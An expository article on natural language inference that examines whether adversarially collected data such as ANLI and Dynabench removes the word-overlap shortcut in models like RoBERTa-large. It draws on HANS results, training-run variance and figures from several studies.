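# Why adversarially collected training data leaves the word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference models

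## Inference datasets, the word-overlap shortcut and adversarial collection

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two short texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and takes the premise as given. It labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis must then be true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if the premise leaves the matter open. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the labels to the people writing hypotheses with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors." The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might or might not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

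Even that contradiction assumes that both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other if there is one boat but are neutral if there are two. They reduced the problem by tying both sentences of every pair to one photograph. The labels still rest on ordinary readers' judgement rather than formal proof. Four more people labelled each pair in a sample of about 57,000. Including the original label, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%.

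NLI is appealing as a test of understanding because it demands little else. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the only hard problem a system must solve to do well at NLI is representing what sentences mean, including their quantifiers, tenses, pronouns and ambiguities. That holds only if a system can't find the right label without using the sentences' meaning, and much of the research on NLI since then has looked for other ways to find it.

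SNLI, from Bowman and colleagues, has 550,152 training pairs with photo captions as premises. MNLI, from Williams and colleagues, has 392,702, with premises from telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, magazine articles and fiction, and its test data add five more genres. For both datasets, paid workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label. FEVER-NLI, a third large training set, recasts a fact-checking dataset as NLI by pairing each claim with retrieved evidence. No model took part in writing any of these hypotheses, so nothing discouraged workers from habits that gave the label away. The crudest such habit, writing an "entailed" sentence by deleting words from the premise, was rare. Hypotheses that differ from their premises only by deletion make up 2.5% of SNLI and 0.9% of MNLI.

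### Pretraining, fine-tuning and RoBERTa-large

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that relate every word in an input to every other word. Researchers train them in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network processes a large body of unlabelled text with some of the words hidden, and learns to predict them from the words on either side. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the word pieces for prediction. *Fine-tuning* adds a small output layer to the pretrained network and trains all the parameters on labelled examples of one task. In 2018 this took about an hour on one specialised processor.

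For NLI, the network takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. It computes a vector C for the marker and converts it into three label probabilities, softmax(CWᵀ), where the weight matrix W has one row per label. Because the two texts share a sequence, the network can compare each hypothesis word with each premise word from the first layer on, which makes word matches very easy to detect. The input also encodes the position of every word, but the network has to learn to use word order during fine-tuning.

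RoBERTa-large is a pretrained transformer from *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), which tested how much of BERT's performance depended on its training recipe. It has the same architecture as BERT-large, with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, but it was trained for longer, in much larger batches, and on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. The training also dropped BERT's auxiliary task of guessing whether two passages belong together. Fine-tuned on MNLI, RoBERTa-large labels 90.2% of the development pairs correctly, against 86.6% for BERT-large. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but it matters here because people wrote most of the adversarial data discussed below to fool it.

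### Lexical overlap

*Lexical overlap* is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Write W(t) for the set of distinct words in a text t, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For a premise p and a hypothesis h,

overlap(p, h) = |W(p) ∩ W(h)| / |W(h)|

In one example, the premise is "the lawyer saw the actor" and the hypothesis is "the actor saw the lawyer". The hypothesis has four distinct words (*the*, *actor*, *saw* and *lawyer*), and all four occur in the premise, so the overlap is 4/4 = 1. But the correct label is neutral, since the lawyer may have seen the actor without the actor seeing the lawyer.

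The measure ignores word order, so it does not distinguish these two sentences. Its denominator counts only hypothesis words, so a long premise makes high overlap easier to reach because it contains more words to match.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, use the same ratio but appear to count repeated words separately, which changes the values slightly. One of their examples pairs "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" with the same sentence about two women. The formula above gives 10/11, and theirs gives 11/12, because *in* occurs twice. The pair is not an entailment despite the near-complete overlap. "A couple sits in the grass" does entail "People are outside", although the two sentences share no words.

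A model uses the *overlap shortcut* when it predicts entailment because overlap is high, regardless of what the sentences mean. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller "base" versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, sorted all of SNLI into seven bins by overlap, and measured accuracy separately for entailments and other pairs. At complete overlap, RoBERTa-base got 99.7% of the entailments right but only 17.6% of the other pairs. In the next bin down, with overlap from 0.8 up to but not including 1, it got 95.9% and 92.7% right. One new word in the hypothesis was enough to remove nearly all of the bias. This may be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because the new word is often enough to determine the answer by itself, as *women* is in the wheelchair example. At very low overlap, the models had the opposite bias and missed many entailments.

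### HANS

The standard test for the shortcut is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of premise-hypothesis pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They had reason to expect models to learn the shortcut, since among MNLI training pairs with complete overlap they counted 2,158 that fit it and only 261 that contradict it. HANS targets three heuristics that a model might have learned.

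| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails… | Pair where this fails | Pair where this works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. |
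| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. |

The three heuristics are nested. Every complete grammatical unit of a sentence is also an unbroken run of its words, and every unbroken run uses only words from the sentence. A model that follows the broadest heuristic, lexical overlap, will therefore fail on the counterexamples to all three. To keep the scores separable, McCoy and colleagues excluded subsequence and constituent cases from the lexical-overlap items, and constituent cases from the subsequence items.

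McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of the three heuristics, five in which the hypothesis follows and five in which it does not. A typical template is "The N₁ near the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun and V for a verb. A program then filled each of the 30 templates in 1,000 ways, producing 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. The vocabulary is small, and nearly any noun in it can be the subject or object of any verb, so a model gains nothing from knowing that students read books and not the reverse. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the relevant grammatical pattern, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

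People find some of the sentences hard. Crowd workers reached 76% accuracy on a sample, and three linguists reached 97%. But the crowd workers were almost equally accurate on entailments (75%) and the rest (77%), which would not happen if they had relied on overlap.

HANS has two labels where MNLI has three. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single class, *non-entailment*, because the choice between the two is unclear for many of their pairs. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral. But listeners would normally take someone who reports only the first to be denying the second, which suggests contradiction. To score a three-label model on HANS, they took its most probable label and counted neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the two probabilities first, or merging the labels before training, made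 little difference.

Because the two classes are the same size, overall accuracy on HANS is the plain mean of the accuracies on each. With a_E for accuracy on entailments and a_N for accuracy on non-entailments,

accuracy = (15,000 · a_E + 15,000 · a_N) / 30,000 = (a_E + a_N) / 2

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other, for an overall accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin flip. Even a model with 70% overall accuracy can get most counterexamples wrong. Accuracy on the non-entailment class, a_N, is the more useful measure, provided that accuracy on the entailment class, a_E, has not collapsed. A model that never answers "entailment" would have a perfect a_N.

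Later results are compared with the first ones on HANS, from McCoy and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy. On HANS entailments it scored 95%, 99% and 98% for the lexical-overlap, subsequence and constituent items, but on non-entailments it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. The average over both classes is about 55%, close to what a model that always answered "entailment" would get. BERT rejected 39% of the false inferences from a conjunction (the doctors saw the presidents and the tourists, so the presidents saw the tourists), but none of those that swapped subject and object, as in the lawyer-and-actor pair above. Three older architectures scored only 1% or 2% on the lexical-overlap non-entailments.

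McCoy and colleagues think BERT most likely had the information to tell subjects from objects, but failed when they were swapped because training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference. They cite separate evidence that the same pretrained model handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires this distinction. If so, the remedy is to change the fine-tuning data, which is also the premise of adversarial collection.

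The result has held up in repeated tests, although the exact numbers vary. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for discovering shortcuts, reports that BERT-base with ordinary training scores 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the lexical-overlap counterexamples, with a spread of almost ten points around that last figure. Rajaee and colleagues got 29.3% on all HANS non-entailments for BERT-base and 48.2% for RoBERTa-base, the latter with a spread of nearly eight points over three training runs. Differences of a few points on HANS counterexamples therefore mean very little unless they are measured over several runs. HANS is also still used to test larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies it, with the same merging of labels, to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on MNLI.

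### One round of adversarial collection

Another line of work tried to change the training data so that shortcuts of any kind would stop working. It had two motives. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) recounts the first, a 2018 finding that a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and never the premise, reached 67% on SNLI and 53% on MNLI, where guessing gets about a third. The second was that benchmarks were lasting only a year or two before new models saturated them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) proposed addressing both problems by having people write examples to fool a live model, and they collected their dataset, ANLI, this way over three rounds.

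A round begins with a *target model* already fine-tuned on the existing NLI data. A crowd worker, the writer, receives a premise and a target label, which the interface words as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. The writer tries to compose a hypothesis that fits the target label but that the model will label differently.

The writer submitted a hypothesis and immediately saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model's top label was wrong, the writer explained in a sentence why the model might have failed, then moved on. If it was right, the writer tried another hypothesis for the same premise and label, using the probabilities as a guide. Writers had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds, and earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed checking. The task accepted any model error and didn't direct writers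 to a particular weakness, so whether they probed the overlap shortcut depended on what they thought of and what fooled the model.

When a model disagrees with a writer, the writer may be wrong, so Nie and colleagues had two other people label each pair on which the model and writer disagreed. If both agreed with the writer, the pair counted as a verified error. If only one did, a third person decided. If the two verifiers agreed on a different label, it replaced the writer's. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which no agreement emerged.

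One pair from the third round shows how a writer could fool the model and how debatable the labels can be. The premise is a very short story in which Greg answers a survey about his living arrangements and "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The target label was contradiction, and the writer offered "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The model predicted entailment. The writer explained that the model could not tell *some* from *all*, and both verifiers chose contradiction. By strict logic the model's prediction is defensible, since anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it. The label relies on the everyday reading of *some* as *not all*. Seven of the nine distinct hypothesis words occur in the premise, an overlap of 0.78. Writers did find pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong label, but this one falls short of the complete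 overlap at which Rajaee and colleagues located the bias.

At the end of the round, Nie and colleagues divided the pairs into training, development and test sets, added the training set to the existing data, and fine-tuned a new model on the combined data as the writers' next target. In rounds two and three, the target was a group of RoBERTa models fine-tuned from different random starting points. One was picked at random for each attempt so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) identify these models as RoBERTa-large in *Dynabench*. They also turned the method into an open platform, which they hoped would create a "virtuous cycle" of better data and better models.

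| Round | Target model | Fine-tuning data of the target | Premise sources | Training pairs | Development / test pairs | Verified errors, share of pairs collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | One BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters | 16,946 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 18.3% |
| A2 | Group of RoBERTa-large models | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER-NLI, A1 | New Wikipedia passages | 45,460 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 8.1% |
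| A3 | Group of RoBERTa-large models | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER-NLI, A1, A2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, longer passages from an older NLI dataset | 100,459 | 1,200 / 1,200 | 8.6% |
| All | | | | 162,865 | 3,200 / 3,200 | 9.5% |

ANLI premises are much longer than SNLI captions. In the samples that Nie and colleagues examined, at least 98% of ANLI premises had more than twenty words, compared with 14% in SNLI. Premise length matters because the overlap formula is lopsided, and a hypothesis can draw its words from anywhere in a paragraph. The model became harder to fool between the first two rounds, as verified errors fell and the average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4. It is unclear whether the A1 data caused this, because the target switched from BERT to RoBERTa and gained FEVER-NLI as training data at the same time. Nie and colleagues also report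 gains from training on ANLI, which need separate treatment.

Writers for ANLI tried to fool a strong model, but most of the 162,865 pairs in the training set did not. In these failed attempts, the model gave the label that the writer intended, and only the writer checked that label. The training set also includes pairs on which verifiers overruled the writer. The development and test sets contain only verified model errors, and the test set includes pairs from writers whose work never enters the training data.

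The three sets together hold about 169,000 pairs. At a verified error rate of 9.5%, roughly 16,000 of these are verified errors, and 6,400 of those are in the development and test sets. That leaves about 10,000 for training, or around 6% of the training pairs. Most of the other training pairs are ones that the target model at the time already labelled as the writer intended.

The procedure gathers counterexamples to the overlap shortcut when writers find them, but it also keeps the pairs on which the shortcut worked. Suppose that a writer with the target label "entailment" copies a phrase from the premise, and the model, following the shortcut, answers "entailment". The writer has failed to fool the model and tries something else, but the failed pair still enters the training set with its entailment label, as one more example of high overlap going together with entailment.

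There are three competing views of how adversarial collection affects the word-overlap shortcut. Nie and colleagues expect it to fix the model, because people can exploit any remaining bias to fool the model, and each success adds training examples until the bias fades. A second view is that the shortcut survives in models such as RoBERTa-large because fooling a model in general does not produce enough counterexamples with complete word overlap. A third view is that HANS is a misleading test of the shortcut, since a model can fail on its odd template sentences and merged labels for reasons that have little to do with overlap.

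## The case that adversarial collection repairs models

Nie and colleagues expect a bias in a model to keep producing "valuable training examples until the bias is mitigated". One of their examples of a bias comes from an early dataset of questions about images, where "2" was the right answer to 39% of questions beginning with "how many", so a model could do well on those questions without using the picture.

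Meta AI's launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), discusses the same case. Anyone could fool a model that always answered "2", so writers would quickly produce many questions with other answers. After training on them, the model would be harder to fool this way, and the writers would look for another weakness. The post compares a fixed benchmark to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and adversarial collection to an oral exam with unexpected questions.

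The overlap shortcut looks like an easy target for this method. A writer who has the premise "the lawyer saw the actor" and the target label "neutral" only has to swap the two nouns. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. If a model relies on a surface cue (a feature of the wording that predicts the label without settling whether the inference holds), there are pairs on which the cue gives the wrong label.
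2. Writers who earn a bonus for fooling the model will find such pairs.
3. Fine-tuning on those pairs makes the model rely on the cue less.
4. The rounds continue for as long as writers can fool the model this way.
5. So the model eventually stops relying on the cue.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Nie and colleagues make their claim about biases in general, so it depends on the unstated assumption that writers will find every bias that matters, and often enough to change the model. The task doesn't guarantee this, since the bonus gives writers a reason to repeat a trick that works, and a bias that nobody tries to exploit produces no training examples.

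*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) turns the argument into a theorem, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Let D be the distribution of all examples of interest, and let E_t be the set of examples the model in round t gets wrong. After each round, writers supply examples from E_t in proportion to how common they are in D. The next model trains on an equal mixture of the original data and the errors from every round so far. The theorem assumes that some model could label everything correctly, and that training always finds a model with no errors on its training mixture.

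Under these assumptions no model repeats a mistake of an earlier one, so the error sets E_0, E_1, E_2 and so on do not overlap. Their probabilities therefore sum to at most 1, which limits how many of them can be large:

number of models with error rate above α ≤ 1/α

With α = 0.05, at most 20 models can be wrong more than 5% of the time, however many rounds there are. A majority vote of three models is always right, because no two of them make the same mistake.

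Shirali and colleagues call their assumption about the writers idealised. It is the hidden premise in mathematical form. Their result also depends on perfect training. If each model keeps a small error rate ε on its training mixture, and the original data are close enough to D, a majority vote after three rounds has an error rate of order ε². There is no general guarantee that further rounds improve on that. An error rate is also an average, so if counterexamples with complete overlap made up 1% of D, a model could fail on every one and still be 99% accurate.

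### Accuracy and error rates on ANLI

The main evidence for this argument comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained models on the data they had collected. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent as they added each dataset. The models are old, so the results are useful for judging the method but not for inferring much about what current systems can do.

| Fine-tuning data | A1 test | A2 test | A3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
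|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| … plus FEVER-NLI | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| … plus A1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| … plus A2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| … plus A3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

From the first row to the last, RoBERTa's accuracy rises by 22 to 26 points on each round's test set, with no loss on the ordinary pairs in SNLI and MNLI. BERT's accuracy on MNLI falls slightly, from 86.7% to 85.6%, after training on all three rounds.

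Many of the A2 and A3 scores are well below the 33% that guessing would get, because the test sets contain only verified model errors. This selection also makes it hard to tell from RoBERTa's scores whether training on one round helps with the next. RoBERTa drops from 24.2% to 19.3% on A2 after training on A1, but the A2 test pairs were chosen because models with that training failed on them.

BERT's results are easier to interpret because it was not a target in rounds two and three. Fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, it scored 28.8% on A3. Adding A1 brought it to 29.3%, adding A2 to 33.4%, and adding A3 itself to 46.1%. Only about a quarter of the total gain came from the earlier rounds. Some of the remaining gain probably reflects the new kinds of text in round three, but if the earlier rounds had removed general biases, they should have raised the A3 score more.

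The rate at which writers fooled the model supports the same conclusion as the accuracy figures. Verified errors fell from 18.33% in round one to 8.07% in round two, but the target model changed at the same time, so the drop provides little evidence about the training data. The rate rose slightly to 8.60% in round three, which introduced the new genres, but it was 6.92% on Wikipedia premises alone.

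That last figure may be the best evidence in these error rates that adversarial training made a model harder to fool. Both rounds used groups of RoBERTa models, Wikipedia text and a limit of ten attempts, but the third-round models had also trained on A2. The effect is small, at just over one percentage point.

### Other explanations for the gains

To test whether the gains came from having more data, Nie and colleagues replaced about 163,000 of the roughly 943,000 training pairs in SNLI and MNLI with the same number from ANLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on A1, from 24.8% to 42.4% on A2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% on A3. Its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by 0.1 points or less. Because the training set stayed the same size, its size can't explain the gains. Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data are more efficient, pair for pair, which is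 clearly true for performance on ANLI.

RoBERTa's improvement on ANLI's test set after training on ANLI doesn't show that adversarial collection helped. ANLI's training and test pairs both have long premises from similar sources, while SNLI's premises are short captions, so RoBERTa may have improved only because its training text resembled the test text.

Nie and colleagues also compared models trained on verified errors from ANLI with models trained on an equal number of its unverified pairs. Both groups have the same kinds of premises and came from the same collection process, but the verified errors were much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on the unverified pairs did no better than chance. Familiarity with long Wikipedia passages therefore doesn't fully explain the gains.

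But the evaluation favours verified errors, because the development sets also consist entirely of them. Most unverified pairs would tend to reinforce the habits that the development pairs penalise. Even if verified errors are more useful for training, they make up only around 6% of ANLI's training set.

A model might also learn the habits of particular writers. On the test pairs from writers who contributed no training data, the fully trained RoBERTa scored 49.7%, against 53.7% on the whole ANLI test set. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, which somewhat understates it. Before any training on ANLI, RoBERTa did slightly better on the unseen writers' pairs (31.4% against 31.1%), so the gap appeared only after training. Still, accuracy on the unseen writers' pairs rose by 18.3 points, compared with 22.6 overall, so individual style can't account for most of the improvement. Habits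 common to all the writers still could, and models that see only the hypothesis do learn some of them.

The most direct evidence of repair comes from the NLI stress tests, a 2018 collection that Nie and colleagues did not write, in which each set of pairs targets one weakness. After tuning on the development portion of each set, RoBERTa scored 62.1% on numerical reasoning when trained without ANLI and 80.6% when trained with it. Adding ANLI also raised its antonym score from 81.6% to 85.9% but barely changed its word-overlap score.

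The writers' choices may explain why models improved so much on numerical reasoning. Nie and colleagues had an expert label the kinds of inference in 500 development pairs per round, and 38% of the pairs from round one and 32% from round two involved numerical or quantitative reasoning. Wikipedia passages are full of dates and ages, and writers used them. So a weakness that writers attacked heavily did shrink on an outside test, as expected from step 3 of the argument. Whether a given shortcut also shrinks depends on whether writers attack it, and the premises seem to have strongly influenced what they tried.

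Nie and colleagues also noticed a limit to the repair. BERT and XLNet, another pretrained network, outperformed the RoBERTa models that writers had targeted in rounds two and three. The researchers concluded that the writers had found examples RoBERTa generally struggles with, a difficulty that "cannot be mitigated by more examples alone".

The comparison behind this was uneven because BERT and XLNet had trained on all three rounds and the RoBERTa targets had not. When all three models train on the full data, RoBERTa scores 48.9% on A2 and 44.4% on A3, BERT scores 48.3% and 43.5%, and XLNet scores 50.7% and 48.3%. With 1,000 to 1,200 test pairs per round, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BERT and RoBERTa are effectively tied and XLNet is probably ahead on A3.

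Even a tie between RoBERTa and BERT is informative, since RoBERTa leads by five points on MNLI with the same training. RoBERTa loses that lead on the pairs that writers chose for defeating it, even after training on nearly 146,000 pairs from the same two rounds, and it still gets more than half of the chosen pairs wrong. The qualification therefore holds under a fairer comparison, but in a weaker form, because more examples helped a great deal but did not fully repair the model.

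### Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues extended the argument from NLI to question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and made a stronger claim. They wrote that "any model biases will be fixed in the limit by annotators exploiting vulnerabilities", provided that earlier rounds still count. This condition addresses the concern that models will forget what they learned earlier while writers concentrate on a new weakness. Because "in the limit" doesn't specify a number of rounds, a bias that survives three rounds doesn't refute the claim.

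Kiela and colleagues also acknowledged other problems. Data collected to fool one model may fit that model too closely, so their fourth round of NLI collection targeted two different architectures. Training only on adversarial questions had made question-answering models worse at ordinary questions, so they recommended mixing the two kinds. A validated ANLI pair cost about $1.00, against $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Because crowd workers now fooled the NLI models less than one time in ten, they expected linguists skilled at probing models to become essential. This is a concession on step 2, because it allows that ordinary writers may miss errors that experts would find.

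The best result for adversarial collection came from hate speech detection. Over four rounds, analysts wrote statements to trick a RoBERTa classifier first trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, and beat the models presented in the HateCheck paper. Proponents of adversarial collection expect this kind of success beyond the collected data, and HateCheck is a closer parallel to HANS than any of the ANLI test sets.

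However, the hate speech data was collected differently from ANLI. The analysts were trained staff who received feedback throughout. For about half of the entries in rounds two to four, they also wrote a minimally edited version with the opposite label, which ANLI's writers were not instructed to do. This edit keeps nearly all the words but changes the answer, so it discourages reliance on wording whether or not the analyst has noticed a particular bias. The hate speech result is therefore good evidence that adversarial rounds help when combined with deliberate counterexamples, but weaker evidence that fooling the model helps on its own.

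Meta AI even said in its launch post that the process "cannot saturate", but it also described the platform as a scientific experiment. *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a news item on the launch, quotes the project as answering "We won't know until we try" to the question of whether it would work.

 

*Dynamic Benchmarks* noted that the method was plainly experimental, and the Dynabench team went on to test it. Slides for the AKBC conference list two of the team's later studies, one on whether adversarial collection helps question answering and one on its effects over many more rounds.

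Facebook meanwhile handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, which counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples. In 2022 MLCommons said the method had proved effective on all four original tasks, but that the data often represent "unusual corner cases" and work best alongside real-world examples. It later merged Dynabench with DataPerf, a project on measuring dataset quality. Kiela and colleagues' guiding hypothesis had been that collecting data with people and models in the loop leads to faster progress. The merged group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, still lists whether it does as its key scientific question.

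By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using Dynabench for other purposes. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, with the leaderboard hosted on Dynabench. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, report a trial with 1,298 participants that used the platform to study how people consult chatbots about symptoms. Participants with a chatbot made no better decisions than those who relied on web searches or their own judgement, even though the models did well on standard medical tests.

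The idea of adversarial rounds has lasted mainly as a way to keep tests difficult. *DeepFact* (2026) treats ANLI and Dynabench as one family of changing benchmarks, alongside those that update their questions as the world changes or draw new ones from real users. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) calls Dynabench the clearest precedent for benchmarks that refresh themselves automatically. Cost is one reason for the interest in automation. *YourBench* (2025), which generates test questions with language models, describes human-in-the-loop collection as expensive and slow to scale.

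## The case that the overlap shortcut remains

Nie and colleagues reported no HANS scores. Their appendix cites HANS among recent hard test sets, but they tested their models on two others, so their results left open whether the shortcut survives training on ANLI. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *WANLI*, to show the value of their new NLI dataset of the same name. They fine-tuned separate copies of RoBERTa-large on WANLI and on several older datasets, including ANLI, and tested them on HANS.

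### HANS scores by training set

The table gives accuracy in percent. Tailor and Z-Aug are sets of machine-generated training pairs. Tailor contains SNLI pairs with hypotheses altered to produce high overlap, and Z-Aug contains pairs that imitate existing NLI data, filtered to remove those that would reinforce known surface cues.

| Fine-tuning data | HANS | ANLI test |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 78.08 | 32.37 |
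| MNLI plus ANLI | 77.94 | 53.84 |
| MNLI with part replaced by ANLI | 79.90 | 54.59 |
| MNLI plus SNLI plus ANLI | 78.65 | 54.21 |
| ANLI alone | 80.58 | 55.21 |
| MNLI plus FEVER-NLI | 76.05 | 35.37 |
| MNLI plus Tailor | 79.03 | 32.87 |
| MNLI plus Z-Aug | 80.52 | 33.37 |
| MNLI plus WANLI | 82.00 | 36.78 |
| WANLI alone | 89.28 | 41.12 |
| ANLI plus WANLI | 88.58 | 56.59 |

Training on ANLI instead of MNLI raises the ANLI score by 22.8 points and the HANS score by 2.5. Adding ANLI to all of MNLI, which is closer to what Nie and colleagues did, leaves the HANS score unchanged.

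Some of this contrast is expected, because a model trained on ANLI has seen thousands of pairs like those in the ANLI test set and none like those in HANS. But adversarial collection was claimed to remove biases, and a removed bias should not reappear on unfamiliar sentences. Three rounds may be too few, which is why a later experiment with twenty rounds matters.

The Z-Aug results make it seem even less likely that adversarial writing produced the small gain on HANS. Adding Z-Aug to MNLI raises the HANS score by 2.4 points, almost exactly as much as switching to ANLI does, although nobody wrote Z-Aug's pairs to fool a model. The ANLI score rises by only one point, so the two scores can evidently change separately.

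The gain may also come from leaving out MNLI rather than adding ANLI. MNLI makes up 71% of the training pairs when ANLI is added to it, 59% when ANLI replaces part of it, and none when ANLI stands alone. HANS accuracy rises in the same order, from 77.94 to 79.90 to 80.58. This explanation is plausible because MNLI's complete-overlap pairs heavily favour entailment.

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found a sharper version of this within MNLI. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS after training on about a quarter of MNLI, with an emphasis on pairs that were hard for it. Adding another 13% of MNLI wiped out its performance on HANS. They could not find a similar subset for BERT-base, so the effect may be fragile.

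### Accuracy on the counterexamples

Liu and colleagues give only overall HANS accuracy, but the earlier formula can be turned round to estimate accuracy on the counterexamples:

a_N = 2 × accuracy − a_E

The missing quantity is a_E, the accuracy on entailments. BERT-base scored 95% to 99% on entailments in the original HANS experiments. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports median accuracies of 90% or higher for RoBERTa-large models trained on newly collected data. The entries in the table below are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that a_E is between 95% and 100%.

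| Fine-tuning data | Counterexamples right if a_E = 95% | Counterexamples right if a_E = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 61.2% | 56.2% |
| MNLI plus ANLI | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| ANLI alone | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| WANLI alone | 83.6% | 78.6% |

On these assumptions, RoBERTa-large trained only on ANLI misclassifies at least a third of the counterexamples but almost none of the entailments. The overlap shortcut would produce this imbalance, though critics of HANS offer other explanations. The shortcut is clearly weaker than in BERT-base, but most of that improvement appears when RoBERTa-large is trained on MNLI alone, so it can't be attributed to ANLI.

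The calculation is least reliable for comparing training sets, because a_E may differ between them. If overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points, a_N has risen by 5 points minus whatever a_E gained. If ANLI raised a_E from 95% to 100%, then a_N, the accuracy on counterexamples, did not change. If ANLI instead made the model answer "entailment" less often, and a_E fell from 98% to 90%, then a_N rose by 13 points, perhaps without any improvement in how the model interprets the sentences. ANLI's training labels slightly favor this second case, since 32% of them are entailments, compared with a third in MNLI.

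### Variation between training runs

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SNLI and MNLI ten times, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy on HANS averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.99 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.17 points on MNLI. If Liu and colleagues' models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. ANLI's 2.5-point gain would then be 1.8 standard deviations, which is only suggestive, while WANLI's 11.2-point gain would be eight standard deviations.

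A set of 30,000 test pairs would normally give a much steadier score. Zhou and colleagues traced the instability to correlations between pairs. Let c_i be 1 if a model gets pair i right and 0 otherwise. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on N pairs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [Σ Var(c_i) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(c_i, c_j)]

If the pairs varied independently, the covariances would be zero and the standard deviation on HANS would be at most 0.25 points. The observed standard deviation is four times that, because many HANS pairs come from the same template and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Each template contributes 1,000 pairs, or 3.3 points of overall accuracy. The gain from ANLI is 750 pairs, so it could come from improvement on a single template.

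Differences between laboratories are larger still. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, report 76.6% on HANS for RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI. Bhargava and colleagues got 79.95% with a standard training program and 82.05% with their own, each averaged over three runs. RoBERTa-large trained without ANLI can therefore score higher on HANS than Liu and colleagues' model trained only on ANLI. ANLI may still have an effect, since a fair comparison needs the same code for both datasets, but any effect is small enough for ordinary training choices to outweigh it.

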